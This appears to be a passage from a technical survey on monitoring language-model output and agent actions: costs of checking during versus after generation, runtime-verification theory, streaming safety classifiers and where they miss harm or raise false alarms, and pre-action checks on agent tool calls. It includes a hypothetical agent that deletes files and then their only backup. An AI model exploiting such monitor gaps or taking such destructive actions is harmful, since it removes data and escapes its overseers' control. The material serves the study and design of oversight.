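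A separate context can help if the model could recognise the error but has already committed to a wrong answer. GPT-4, for example, rejected most of its own false justifications in a new session. But a new session can't supply a fact the model never learned, or correct one it learned wrongly. Nor does it always help with other errors. In Song's experiment with planted errors, reviewing in a new session was hardly better than reviewing in the original one.

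Combining checkers that use different evidence seems more promising. Singh and Pawar's results allow a rough test of this, because two very different checkers examined the same planted errors. In the first agent's text, GPT-4o, which judged by plausibility, missed 28.0% of the errors, and the program with reference values missed 8.1%. Both missed 2.3% of the errors, which is the share expected if their misses were independent. By contrast, repeating the program's check at later handoffs added very little.

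When GPT-4o and the program checked the last agent's text, 23.7% of the errors were missed by both, compared with the 16% expected if their misses were independent. Some errors had probably disappeared from the text by then, so neither checker could find them. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-4o would detect its own mistakes.

Tests and error messages can provide evidence that the writer lacks. Rahman and colleagues found that agents repairing software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, but usually still solved the task because failing tests exposed the problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes learned models that predict whether a step is right from programs that test it against a declared rule. A program applies its rule consistently, but the rule can contain the writer's mistake.

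For example, the model may assume that the month comes first when it writes the program that sorts a company's orders by date, and then write a test that also treats 03/04/2026 as 4 March. The faulty program would pass, even if the test ran in a separate session. A test based on the company's own description of its date format would treat the date as 3 April, and the program would fail.

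## What monitoring costs in time and computation

The formulas for how often to check express what each check requires as a number of tokens. That works for comparing computation, but readers also care about time, which depends on whether the model stops writing while the check runs.

### Waiting for the verdict or writing on

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, and a checker takes one second to judge each passage of 100 tokens. If the model waits for each result, every passage takes three seconds instead of two. If the model keeps writing during the check, a passed check causes no delay. If the check fails, the software discards the 50 or so tokens the model wrote during it, which wastes one second.

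Pausing generation for each check therefore adds one second per check, while running the checks alongside generation adds a second only when a check fails. An 8,000-token text takes 160 seconds to write and needs 80 checks. If four of them fail, pausing adds 80 seconds and running alongside adds about four, not counting the time to rewrite the faulty passages.

With enough processors, a post hoc check can cover all 80 passages at once because the whole text already exists. The table compares the schedules for a text without errors.

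| When the checks run | First passage checked after | Last passage checked after |
|---|---|---|
| After each passage, while the model waits | 3 seconds | 240 seconds |
| After each passage, while the model writes on | 3 seconds | 161 seconds |
| At the end, all at once | 161 seconds | 161 seconds |
| At the end, one after another | 161 seconds | 240 seconds |

The checker does the same 80 seconds of work in every row.

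Running checks while the model writes helps less if the checker is slow. If each check took three seconds, a single checker would fall further behind with every passage and finish 82 seconds after the model. The software would also discard more text after each error, because the model would have written more by the time the checker found it.

Running a checker alongside the language model also saves less time if the two share a processor. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a second model that checks the text needs GPU capacity too. If the GPU is already fully busy, each second of checking delays the writing by a second, even when both models run at once. Elimelech and colleagues raise this objection to using models as checkers. Their algebra program runs on the computer's ordinary processor and leaves the GPU free.

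### Four measures of cost

Papers that call a method efficient may mean that it lowers any of four measures: the delay before the reader sees the first word, the total time until the text is finished and checked, the total number of tokens, or the processor load, which is the share of the hardware's capacity that writing and checking use. The token count should include tokens that the checker generates.

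These measures need not move together. The checks in *interwhen* can add tokens without delaying the answer, because they run alongside the reasoning and interrupt it only when one fails. (Only actions that change something outside the text have to wait for a verdict.)

The table shows what five studies measured in their main results. One of them, *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that checks many prefixes of a draft at once.

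| Study | First visible word | Total time | Tokens | Processor load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | no | repair only | written, checked and repaired | memory only |
| Yao and colleagues | no | as tokens per second | no | no |
| *interwhen* | no | no | including the checks | no |
| Elimelech and colleagues | no | no | the writer's (the checker uses none) | processor time per check |
| Long and colleagues | no | no | the writer's | no |

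None of these studies measured the delay before the first visible word, where checks during generation should have their clearest advantage over checks at the end.

When methods are compared by token count, the result can depend on which tokens are included. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counts every token a model generates, including critiques and checks that the reader never sees. It uses this measure rather than time because time depends on the hardware and on how much of the work runs in parallel. But a count of generated tokens leaves out the model's input. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a model that had failed to prove a theorem either started afresh or tried again with feedback, which the paper calls repair. A fresh attempt had 120 input tokens on average, compared with 2,123 for an attempt with the longest feedback. One form of repair did as well as fresh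 attempts when only generated tokens were counted, but fell behind when input tokens were included.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) measures time directly and divides it into time spent writing the reasoning, writing intermediate answers and running the checker. A checker with 7 billion parameters added much more time than the paper's own checker because it had to run in full for each intermediate answer.

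### Repairing sentences while the model writes

Streaming-VR, a system by Ko and colleagues, uses one model to write the answer, a second to judge each new sentence, and a third to rewrite the sentences that fail. The third can be the same model as either of the others. They trained the judge on true sentences and on false versions that GPT-4o made by inserting wrong details. In tests where guessing would be right half the time, a judge based on Mistral 7B was right 86.8% of the time on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and 81.7% of the time on QuoteSum, where answers combine quotations from several sources.

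Full-VR, which rewrites the whole answer after any failure, used the same verdicts as Streaming-VR. When GPT-4o made the repairs, the two versions scored similarly on both datasets, but Streaming-VR used 39.8% fewer repair tokens on ASQA and 31.5% fewer on QuoteSum.

The quality of the repaired answers depended mainly on which model made the repairs. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the ASQA questions from memory, its combined score for text quality and correctness was 28.4. Sentence-level repair raised this to 28.6 when Mistral 7B made the repairs, 28.8 when Llama did and 32.2 when GPT-4o did. When GPT-4o both wrote and repaired the answers, their score for covering a question's different meanings fell with either version. Ko and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was correcting sentences that were already good.

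Repairing a faulty answer took an average of 3.07 seconds with Streaming-VR and 5.98 seconds with Full-VR, so Streaming-VR was 1.95 times as fast. These times cover only the repair, not the writing of the original answer, and were measured with Llama as the repairer, which barely improved the answers. When Llama answered ASQA questions from memory, Full-VR rewrote 1.85 times as many tokens as Streaming-VR. Most of the time saved therefore probably came from rewriting less text, which a system that checks answers after generation could also do.

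The experiment may also have left the writing model's input unchanged. Ko and colleagues split the model's answers into sentences and treated the sentences as if they arrived one at a time. If the answers were already complete, repairing one sentence could not have improved later ones, so the similar scores are not evidence about whether early repair prevents further errors.

Ko and colleagues calculate that if judging and repair keep pace with the writing, only the last sentence adds any delay. But a model that keeps writing during a repair is continuing from the faulty sentence. In the company report, it might already have stated the wrong profit by the time the repaired cost figure was ready. To prevent that, a live version would have to wait for the repair or discard what the model wrote in the meantime.

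### Judging many prefixes in one pass

A language model writes one token at a time but can read many at once, so judging a text takes much less time than writing it. The system by Yao and colleagues uses this difference. A small model, Qwen3-8B, writes a complete draft at about four times the speed of a large one, Qwen3-235B. The large model then judges the draft. Its confidence is

$$\text{conf} = \frac{P(\text{Correct})}{P(\text{Correct}) + P(\text{Incorrect})}$$

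where the two probabilities are those it assigns to each word as its verdict. If the confidence is at least 0.998, the system accepts the draft.

Otherwise the large model looks for the part of the draft worth keeping. Judging the first 40 tokens, then the first 80 and so on would normally take a separate pass for each prefix. Yao and colleagues instead add a request for a verdict on each prefix to the end of the draft, and give each request access only to the draft tokens in its prefix. The large model processes all the requests in one pass, keeps the last good prefix and writes the rest itself.

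In one example, a boy sells two thirds of his cards for $1.50 each, buys a $100 ticket and has $50 left. The draft was right that he earns one dollar for every card he started with, but it set his earnings at $50 and answered 50 cards. The large model kept the algebra, corrected the earnings to $150 and answered 150 cards.

| Test | Small model | Large model | Combined system | Speed relative to the large model |
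|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 94.0% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 4.29 |
| Competition mathematics | 76.4% | 70.8% | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Exam questions | 77.6% | 86.8% | 82.8% | 1.46 |
| Harder exam questions | 56.8% | 66.8% | 63.6% | 1.62 |
| Graduate-level science | 36.4% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 1.25 |

In the last three rows, the system recovers only 57 to 68% of the difference in accuracy between the small model and the large one, though Yao and colleagues call the loss negligible. They also tested the system on programming, but they told the judge to accept almost any code that attempted the task, so those results are little evidence about prefix checking. With a different pair of models, the system was slightly slower than the large model alone on the science questions.

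The system's speed depends on keeping the good text from a rejected draft. When the large model had to start from scratch instead, the system was slower on most tests than the large model alone.

Yao and colleagues also compared their system with SpecReason, in which the small model writes 40 tokens and waits for the large model to accept or replace them. Accuracy was similar, but their system, which judges the prefixes together at the end, was much faster. The two systems also score and repair text differently, so the waiting may not explain all of the difference in speed. Still, the result goes against the usual expectation that earlier checks save time.

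This system has features of both post hoc and interleaved checks. It checks the draft after it is complete, but each verdict uses only the text up to one point, as in an interleaved check, and the model resumes from that point. The system can also pause the draft after 300 tokens, evaluate the prefixes so far and hand over to the large model early, which is an ordinary interleaved check.

However, a reader might wait longer for the first word than with the large model alone, which could show it almost immediately. The small model would take about a second to write a 400-token draft, and the system can't safely show any of the draft until it has been checked.

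### Keeping to a fixed budget

Another way to limit the time and computation spent on monitoring is to decide in advance how much checking to do. In runtime verification, a program that takes time $R$ on its own and $R + M$ with monitoring has an overhead of $M/R$. The waiting writer above has an overhead of 50%.

*Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, by Huang, Seyster and colleagues, describes a system that lets the user set a target overhead, such as 10%. A controller keeps measuring the overhead, switches monitoring off when the overhead nears the target and switches it on again when the overhead is low enough. In one application, the monitor records the lowest and highest values of each integer variable. Skipping an update can make the recorded range too narrow. With a 10% target, the recorded ranges were typically at least 90% as wide as the true ones, because updates close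 together in time often have similar values.

Despite that average, monitoring failed completely for some variables. In a file-compression program, the most frequently updated variable changed 2.5 billion times, while others changed only once or twice. The simpler of two controllers recorded no usable range for three variables with between 10 and 100 updates, because those updates came during busy periods, when it had switched monitoring off. The second controller, which gave each part of the program its own share of the budget, did better on rarely updated variables but worse on those with more than a million updates.

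Gaps in monitoring also make the verdicts less certain. Suppose the rule is that no payment may come before a login. If the monitor is off during the login, it will record a payment without one and raise a false alarm. If it is off during the payment, it may miss a real violation. Kalajdzic (2013) describes a way to estimate this uncertainty by using a statistical model of the program to calculate which states the program was probably in during the gap. The monitor can then report the probability of a violation, but not a definite verdict.

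When a monitor checks only part of a text, the loss of certainty depends on the requirement. If the text must contain no invented citations, finding one is enough to be certain that it fails, but if the monitor finds none, there may still be some among the citations it skipped.

Checking a random fifth of the passages would cut the waiting writer's overhead from 50% to 10%. If four passages each contained one error, a perfect checker would then have a 59% chance of finding at least one error, but only a 0.16% chance of finding all four. The good results for variable ranges in programs are unlikely to carry over to text, because a correct sentence about staff is little evidence that the next sentence, about profit, is correct. But unlike a program's past events, a skipped sentence is still there after generation, so a post hoc check can cover it.

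### Models that check themselves too often

Reasoning models also check their own work, which always delays the next step because a model can't write it while rechecking the last one. Long and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the steps that four models took on mathematics problems. Steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning often made up about a third or more of the total. For Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and the others mostly tried a new approach. Rechecks made up a larger share on easier problems, where they are presumably less useful.

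The 85 to 95% of rechecks that only confirmed an earlier result weren't necessarily wasteful, since even a perfect checker rarely finds errors in text that has few. With one error per 2,000 tokens, a perfect check every 320 tokens would find no error 85% of the time. Removing the rechecks and measuring the effect would be a better test of whether they are useful.

Long and colleagues did this with a small classifier that detected when a model was starting a recheck. The software then inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. In one condition, it inserted the sentence every time. In another, it first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of those 30 had been unnecessary. The table gives average accuracy and length over five sets of problems.

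| Model | Rechecks allowed | All suppressed | Some suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0%, 11,361 tokens | 79.6%, 10,071 tokens | 81.4%, 10,386 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9%, 10,293 tokens | 81.2%, 8,988 tokens | 83.5%, 9,379 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 66.7%, 8,386 tokens | 64.2%, 7,467 tokens | 65.8%, 7,736 tokens |

Suppressing every recheck saved 11 to 13% of tokens but reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, because it also removed the few rechecks that corrected something. Selective suppression saved 8 to 9% and left accuracy roughly unchanged. The saving of up to 20.3% in the paper's summary comes from suppressing every recheck on one set of problems, where the selective method saved 16.8%.

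At 50 tokens a second, the selective method would shorten Qwen3-8B's average response from 227 seconds to 208. Most of the response time passes before the reader sees an answer, so the answer would also start sooner. The estimate excludes the time for the classifier and the lookup, which Long and colleagues expect to be short.

Asking a model to check its own work can add computation with little benefit. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) describes a method in which GPT-5 writes down the equations for a financial problem before solving it. In one variant, the model also had to reread the problem and correct any wrong equations before continuing. This added 647 tokens per answer, an increase of 29%. The model approved its equations in all 200 answers without revising any, although about 36% of the final answers were wrong. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, or one problem.

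## Stopping or changing output before it takes effect

In most of the comparisons so far, finding an error late wasted tokens but did no lasting harm, because the software could discard the faulty text and have the model write it again. Rewriting is not enough once a shareholder has read the wrong cost figure, or an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. To prevent the harm, a check has to finish before the output takes effect, which can be in the middle of a run or long after the model has stopped writing.

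### Results that nobody can take back

Engineers met this difficulty in systems that recover from crashes. A computer can return to a checkpoint, but a printer can't take back a printed character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has paid out. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) call this the output commit problem in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can restore the state that produced that output, whatever fails later. Otherwise a bank's computer might return to a checkpoint from before a withdrawal and have no record of it.

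The survey covers machines that fail by stopping. A language model can also fail by writing something false, so a system that uses one needs the stricter rule of holding output until it passes a check. This delays what the reader sees. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, an answer has 16 sentences of 25 tokens, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. The first text appears after 8.2 seconds if the software holds the whole answer, or after 0.7 seconds if it holds one sentence at a time.

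Both versions check every sentence before the reader sees it, but the second version has to decide on each sentence without seeing the later ones. If the last sentence of the company report contradicts the second sentence, a checker without the accounts can't notice until the last sentence is generated. By then the reader has already seen the second sentence, and the software can only add a correction.

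Messages inside a system are easier to withdraw, provided that every recipient rolls back too. Elnozahy and colleagues explain that if a sender returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must return to a point before the message arrived. This can force further rollbacks, sometimes all the way to the start, which engineers call the domino effect. If one agent withdraws the company report, a second agent has to discard the letter it based on the report, which is possible only before the letter is posted.

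### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is stop a program that is about to break a rule. Every violation of a safety property shows up in a bad prefix.

The monitor observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor can't observe later steps, so it must reject an unacceptable beginning even if the program might later correct it, because the program might end there. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

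For text, the second step is the most restrictive. Suppose a report must cite at least one source. Every report begins without one, so a monitor that rejects every beginning that breaks the rule would stop all reports at the first word. Treating the end marker as part of the text formally makes the rule a safety property, so the monitor could instead stop the model just before it ends a report without a source. But by then the reader would already have seen the entire report.

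### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. They call these monitors edit automata. Let $\sigma$ be the run that the program attempts, $\tau$ the run that actually takes effect, and $P$ the set of acceptable runs. A good monitor must meet two requirements:

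$$\tau \in P \text{ for every } \sigma, \qquad \text{and if } \sigma \in P, \text{ then } \tau \cong \sigma$$

The symbol $\cong$ means the two runs have the same meaning. The first requirement, soundness, is that whatever takes effect is acceptable. The second, transparency, is that the monitor doesn't change the meaning of acceptable runs. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A monitor that blocks everything is sound, as long as doing nothing is acceptable, and a monitor that never intervenes is transparent. An imperfect checker violates soundness when it misses an error and transparency when it raises a false alarm.

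An edit automaton can hold back a program's actions while the program continues as if they had happened. Once the run so far is acceptable, the automaton carries out everything it held. Databases treat transactions in a similar way. Under the rule about sources, the monitor would hold the report until a sentence cited a source, then release everything up to that point. If no source appeared, it would release nothing.

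For programs that always end, this method can enforce any property, provided that the monitor can decide whether a finite run is acceptable and that doing nothing is acceptable. A model's output always ends, so in principle the result covers every requirement on a single text that a checker can judge. For some requirements, the monitor must hold the text until it is complete, which makes it an ordinary check after generation and before release.

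The method can fail for programs that run forever. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the previous one. It does close every file, but at least one is always open, so the monitor would hold everything back forever.

A monitor also can't simulate an action if the program needs its real result. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. The monitor can't hold the email until it sees what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. A monitor is also limited in which actions it can insert. In an earlier paper, *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker point out that a monitor may be unable to complete an exchange of signed documents because it lacks a party's private key.

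*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from actions that it can only observe. A monitor whose only power is to halt the system can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an action that it controls. For example, it can enforce a rule that forbids a login for three units of time after a failed attempt, because it can block the login. It can't enforce a rule that requires the system to deliver whatever a user requests within three units of time, even though that rule is a safety property. The event that breaks the rule is a tick of the clock, which the monitor can't prevent.

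A monitor's position in the software determines which streamed tokens it can block. If it reads each token after the token has appeared on the screen, it can block only later tokens. If a short buffer holds the model's output before it is displayed, the monitor can also block the token it is reading.

### Fixed rules for streamed text

Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes a filter that works this way. Each of its rules consists of two patterns, and a text breaks the rule if both appear anywhere in it. One of Frost's test rules forbids the words "color" and "shape" in the same text. The filter checks each chunk of text before releasing it. If it has already released "color" and the next chunk is "shape", it withholds that chunk and ends the response.

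If a chunk ends in "color", the pattern matches, but the match disappears if the next chunk begins with an "s", because "colors" is a different word. The filter must therefore be able to withdraw a match. It still blocks "shape" at once, although "shapes" might have followed. This follows from Schneider's second step, since the response might end there and leave the reader with a forbidden text.

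Frost proves that the filter always makes the same decision as a slower program that rereads the entire text before each release. The two never disagreed in about 202,000 test cases. With chunks of 64 characters, the filter processed a text of 16,384 characters in 30 milliseconds, while rereading took 97 milliseconds. With chunks of 512 characters, rereading was faster, at 12 milliseconds against 29, because larger chunks require fewer rereadings. Frost acknowledges that these results don't show that the rules catch harmful text. The filter has also usually released the first word of a forbidden pair before it acts.

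### Classifiers that read along

Detecting harmful text, rather than just certain words, usually takes a trained classifier. Three recent classifiers process a response token by token but use different criteria for stopping.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents one classifier that reads whole responses and another that labels each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe. To prevent false alarms, the second classifier flags a response only when it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. To find where harm begins in the training examples, the researchers had several models continue each response from every point. They marked a token as the beginning of harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged that the text so far was already unsafe.

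*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming content monitor, a classifier that counts suspicious tokens and stops the model when the count reaches a limit. Raising the limit across the range tested increased precision (the share of alarms that were correct) from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a classifier called StreamGuard to forecast harm. For each prefix in the training data, four models wrote four continuations each, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average harmfulness of the 16 continuations. It can therefore flag a response before anything harmful appears. But a prefix that usually leads to harm can also have harmless continuations, so a forecast will sometimes stop a response that would have been acceptable. When the researchers trained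 on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, the classifier stopped more harmful responses in time but raised false alarms on 6.8% of a set of harmless ones, up from 4.5%.

The table compares the F1 scores of streaming classifiers with those of classifiers that read the whole response. For Li and colleagues, each figure is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. The last column gives the score when a classifier trained on whole responses judged unfinished ones.

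| Classifier | Whole response | Trained for streaming | Whole-response classifier on unfinished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 83.7 | 81.8 | not reported |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | not reported |
| Li and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 97.9 | 87.8 |
| Li and colleagues, 7 billion | 92.8 | 97.5 | 78.6 |

Qwen3Guard scores two or three points lower when it checks a response as it is being generated than when it checks the whole response. The gap is similar for StreamGuard, which scored 81.9 on six sets of responses where the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 83.6 with the whole response. Streaming's better result in the last row is a poor reason to prefer it, because the 7-billion-parameter classifier for whole responses did worse than the smaller one, so its training probably went badly.

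The last column shows why a developer can't simply run an ordinary classifier on unfinished text. The 7-billion-parameter classifier wrongly flagged 37% of harmless responses. It had learned only from complete texts, and each extra check gave it another chance to raise a false alarm. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, found the same problem on responses that include the model's reasoning. Four open classifiers designed for whole responses flagged 27% to 59% of safe responses at some point, compared with 13% for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard.

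### How much the reader sees before a stop

The monitor by Li and colleagues stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and it stopped more than 80% of these responses within the first 30% of their tokens. Harmful responses in the study's data average about 416 words, so a reader watching the text appear would have seen roughly 75 words before the monitor stopped the response.

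Where an alarm falls in a response matters less than how close it is to the harmful content. To test the Qwen3Guard classifier, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses, and the classifier's first alarm fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. Reasoning was harder to judge, and in 569 responses that included it, the classifier detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens 66.8% of the time.

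Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 responses to compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard, both with 8 billion parameters.

| | Stopped by the end of the unsafe sentence | Stopped later | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

A stop at the end of the unsafe sentence counts as timely here, although the reader would already have seen the whole sentence if the output were not buffered. In 91% of the responses the unsafe sentence is the first one, so the test provides little evidence about harm that develops slowly.

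SentGuard, the system by Yu and colleagues, holds each sentence in a buffer until a classifier has checked the text up to that point, while the model writes the next sentence. Across five sets of responses, it detected 90.5% of the unsafe ones within two sentences, so the reader would have seen at most one sentence of those. It also flagged 7.4% of safe responses, and 15.2% in the worst of the five sets. The classifier is also given the user's request, so some of the early alarms may be caused more by the request than by the answer.

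A system with a buffer can also replace text instead of ending the response. The Qwen3Guard researchers added their streaming classifier to a system called CARE, which keeps a buffer of 40 tokens, rolls back when the classifier flags a problem and has the model try again up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful requests, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses that a larger model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% without reasoning and from 43.8% to 72.0% with it. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with it, or about 1.4 and 2 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The researchers did not test a version that held the whole response, checked it and tried again, so it is unclear whether checking early contributed to the gain.

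### Checks before an agent acts

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as read a file or make a payment. Basin and colleagues describe an arrangement that suits tool calls well. The program submits each controllable action to a monitor before taking it, and if the monitor rejects the action, the program continues with a different one. An agent can read the rejection and change its plan. The checks can be fast, as they are in *Look Before You Leap*.

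Checking each call separately can miss harm that results from several calls together. Suppose an agent may delete a file if a backup exists, and may delete any backup more than 30 days old. While clearing a full disk, it deletes last year's accounts, which have a backup. An hour later it deletes the backup, which is 60 days old. Both calls follow the rules, but together they leave no copy of the accounts.

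The rule that at least one copy of every file must remain is a safety property. Only a deletion can break it, so a monitor that controls deletions can enforce it. If a file has two copies, the monitor can record the deletion of one and block the deletion of the other. A review at the end of the day would detect the loss of both copies just as reliably, but too late to prevent it.

The memory also has to cover everyone who can delete files. If one agent manages the files and another manages the backups, and each has its own monitor, neither monitor records both deletions. Schneider shows that several monitors together enforce all of their separate rules, but here neither rule covers both copies. The two agents need a shared record, and the software must check and delete in a single step. Otherwise both agents could pass the check while both copies still exist, and then each delete one.

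Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read one. For an agent, the rule prevents a harmful combination of two permitted calls, such as reading a customer's records and then emailing them to a stranger. But it also stops the agent from reading a price list and then emailing a colleague about lunch. Bauer and colleagues call this conservative enforcement, meaning that everything that takes effect is acceptable, but the monitor also blocks some harmless runs.

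A more exact rule would forbid only emails that reveal what was in the file. No monitor of this kind can enforce that rule exactly, because whether an email reveals the file's contents depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, which a single run can't show. A designer therefore has to accept some unnecessary refusals or have a person approve the doubtful emails.

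Some actions can wait for a more thorough check. An agent that clears a disk could work on a copy of the folders, and the software could apply the changes only after a checker had compared the copy with the original. The checker could then review the deletions together and reject them before any data was lost. Holding actions back works for file changes because the agent can continue with the copy as if it were real. It doesn't work for an email whose answer the agent needs, so the email has to be checked before the agent sends it.

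## Why correct steps do not guarantee a correct result

The agent that deleted last year's accounts and then their backup passed a check on each deletion, yet it destroyed the only two copies. Similarly, a report can be wrong as a whole even if a monitor has approved every sentence, so the whole report still needs checking. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on checking claims against documents, judges claims by their parts in one experiment, counting a claim as supported if the document supports all of its atomic facts. Splitting claims in this way took two to four times as much computation and did not consistently improve accuracy.

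### The argument and its premises

The case for skipping the final check rests on four premises:

1. The checker examines everything the text conveys.
2. Everything the checker approves is true.
3. True statements add up to a true account.
4. That account answers the question the user asked.

If all four hold, a final check adds nothing. But each of them can fail even though every check passes.

A checker can judge only the claims extracted for it. The extraction prompt in *TriQua* (2026) keeps objective claims and drops opinions, so "The innovative Company X released Product Y" becomes "Company X released Product Y". By the same rule, "The financially secure company made a profit of €3 million" would probably become a claim about profit alone. If the company owes €40 million that it can't repay, the sentence is badly misleading, but the checker would not check "financially secure". Similarly,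 an equation checker does not check anything between the equations.

The extraction method also affects which claims get checked. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. Some of the difference may be due to how finely each method splits sentences, since a sentence about a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships can count as one claim or three.

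The second premise fails if the checker tests only whether each step follows from the ones before. Suppose a shop's model reasons that delivery is free for orders over €100, that a customer's order is €120, and that delivery is therefore free. The inference is valid, but if the shop raised the limit to €150 last month, the customer has to pay for delivery. The checker can also approve a wrong conclusion if it works from a shortened premise. If delivery is free only within Germany and the checker is given just "free over €100", it will approve free delivery to France.

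Omissions and misleading combinations break the third premise. Suppose the company report correctly gives a profit of €3 million but doesn't mention that the previous year's profit was €6 million. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) calls this a comparative omission, one of eight common types it identifies from samples of 500 English and 500 Chinese news articles. Checking the sentences in the report cannot reveal the missing figure. *RCMN* (2026) found that models given only a claim and its context could often tell how readers would interpret the claim, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when that depended on omitted information.

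True statements can also combine into a false paragraph. Suppose one Anna Berg was born in 1950 and another won an Olympic medal in 2012. If a biography says "Anna Berg was born in 1950. She won an Olympic medal in 2012", a search would confirm both claims, but they are true of different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that open models write such paragraphs and that FActScore, which checks each fact separately, rates them too highly.

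The order of events can also mislead. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, who left her partner Mike after he was violent towards her and later went out with John. A text that puts the outing before the violence suggests that Amy provoked Mike, even though both events happened. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rearrange the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, then tested whether checkers preferred the accurate versions. Guessing would score 50%. FActScore scored 50.5%, and GPT-4o mini scored 64.2% when it judged whole texts. Reading the whole text helped, but this small model still missed many distortions.

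The fourth premise fails when the model misreads the question. Suppose a shareholder asks for the company's profit after tax. The model subtracts costs of €9 million from revenue of €12 million and answers €3 million. Both figures match the accounts and the subtraction is right, but the result is the profit before tax. With tax at 25%, the answer should be €2.25 million.

In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, up to 25% of the wrong answers from the four lowest-ranked models contained every intermediate result that the benchmark checks for. Some of these answers may have gone wrong only after the last of those results.

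### When the argument succeeds

For a proof or a calculation, the argument can be made exact. Let $\Gamma$ be the starting premises and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the steps. Suppose everything in $\Gamma$ is true and

$$s_i \text{ follows from } \Gamma \text{ and } s_1, \dots, s_{i-1} \quad \text{for every } i$$

Then $s_1$ is true, so $s_2$ is true, and so on up to $s_n$. (Steps under a temporary supposition need the bookkeeping that formal proof systems provide.) The result is correct if the steps cover everything between the premises and the conclusion, the checker tests each step against its actual premises, and $s_n$ answers the question.

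A checker can test each step as the model writes it, but it can't confirm that nothing is missing or that the last step answers the question until the text is complete. So even when every step is correct, a final check is still needed, though it can be very short, such as comparing the last line of a calculation with the question.

Prose rarely meets the first condition, because readers infer more than the sentences state. *SoK* reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and related fields and found no criterion in them for when splitting a claim into atomic facts preserves its truth. It also warns that a truth-preserving split may still lose what the original implied.

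### Machine-checked proof as the best case

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A program called the kernel accepts a theorem only if the proof derives it from stated axioms. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a function closely linked to the prime numbers equals zero.

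The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The formal statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

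A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to be verified almost entirely by checking its steps. The zeta function has infinitely many nontrivial zeros, so no number of calculated examples could confirm the hypothesis. After the steps are checked, someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

That can go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

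$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$ make the statement false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof, so this mistake should be noticed. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a trivial proof because the theorem would apply to no numbers.

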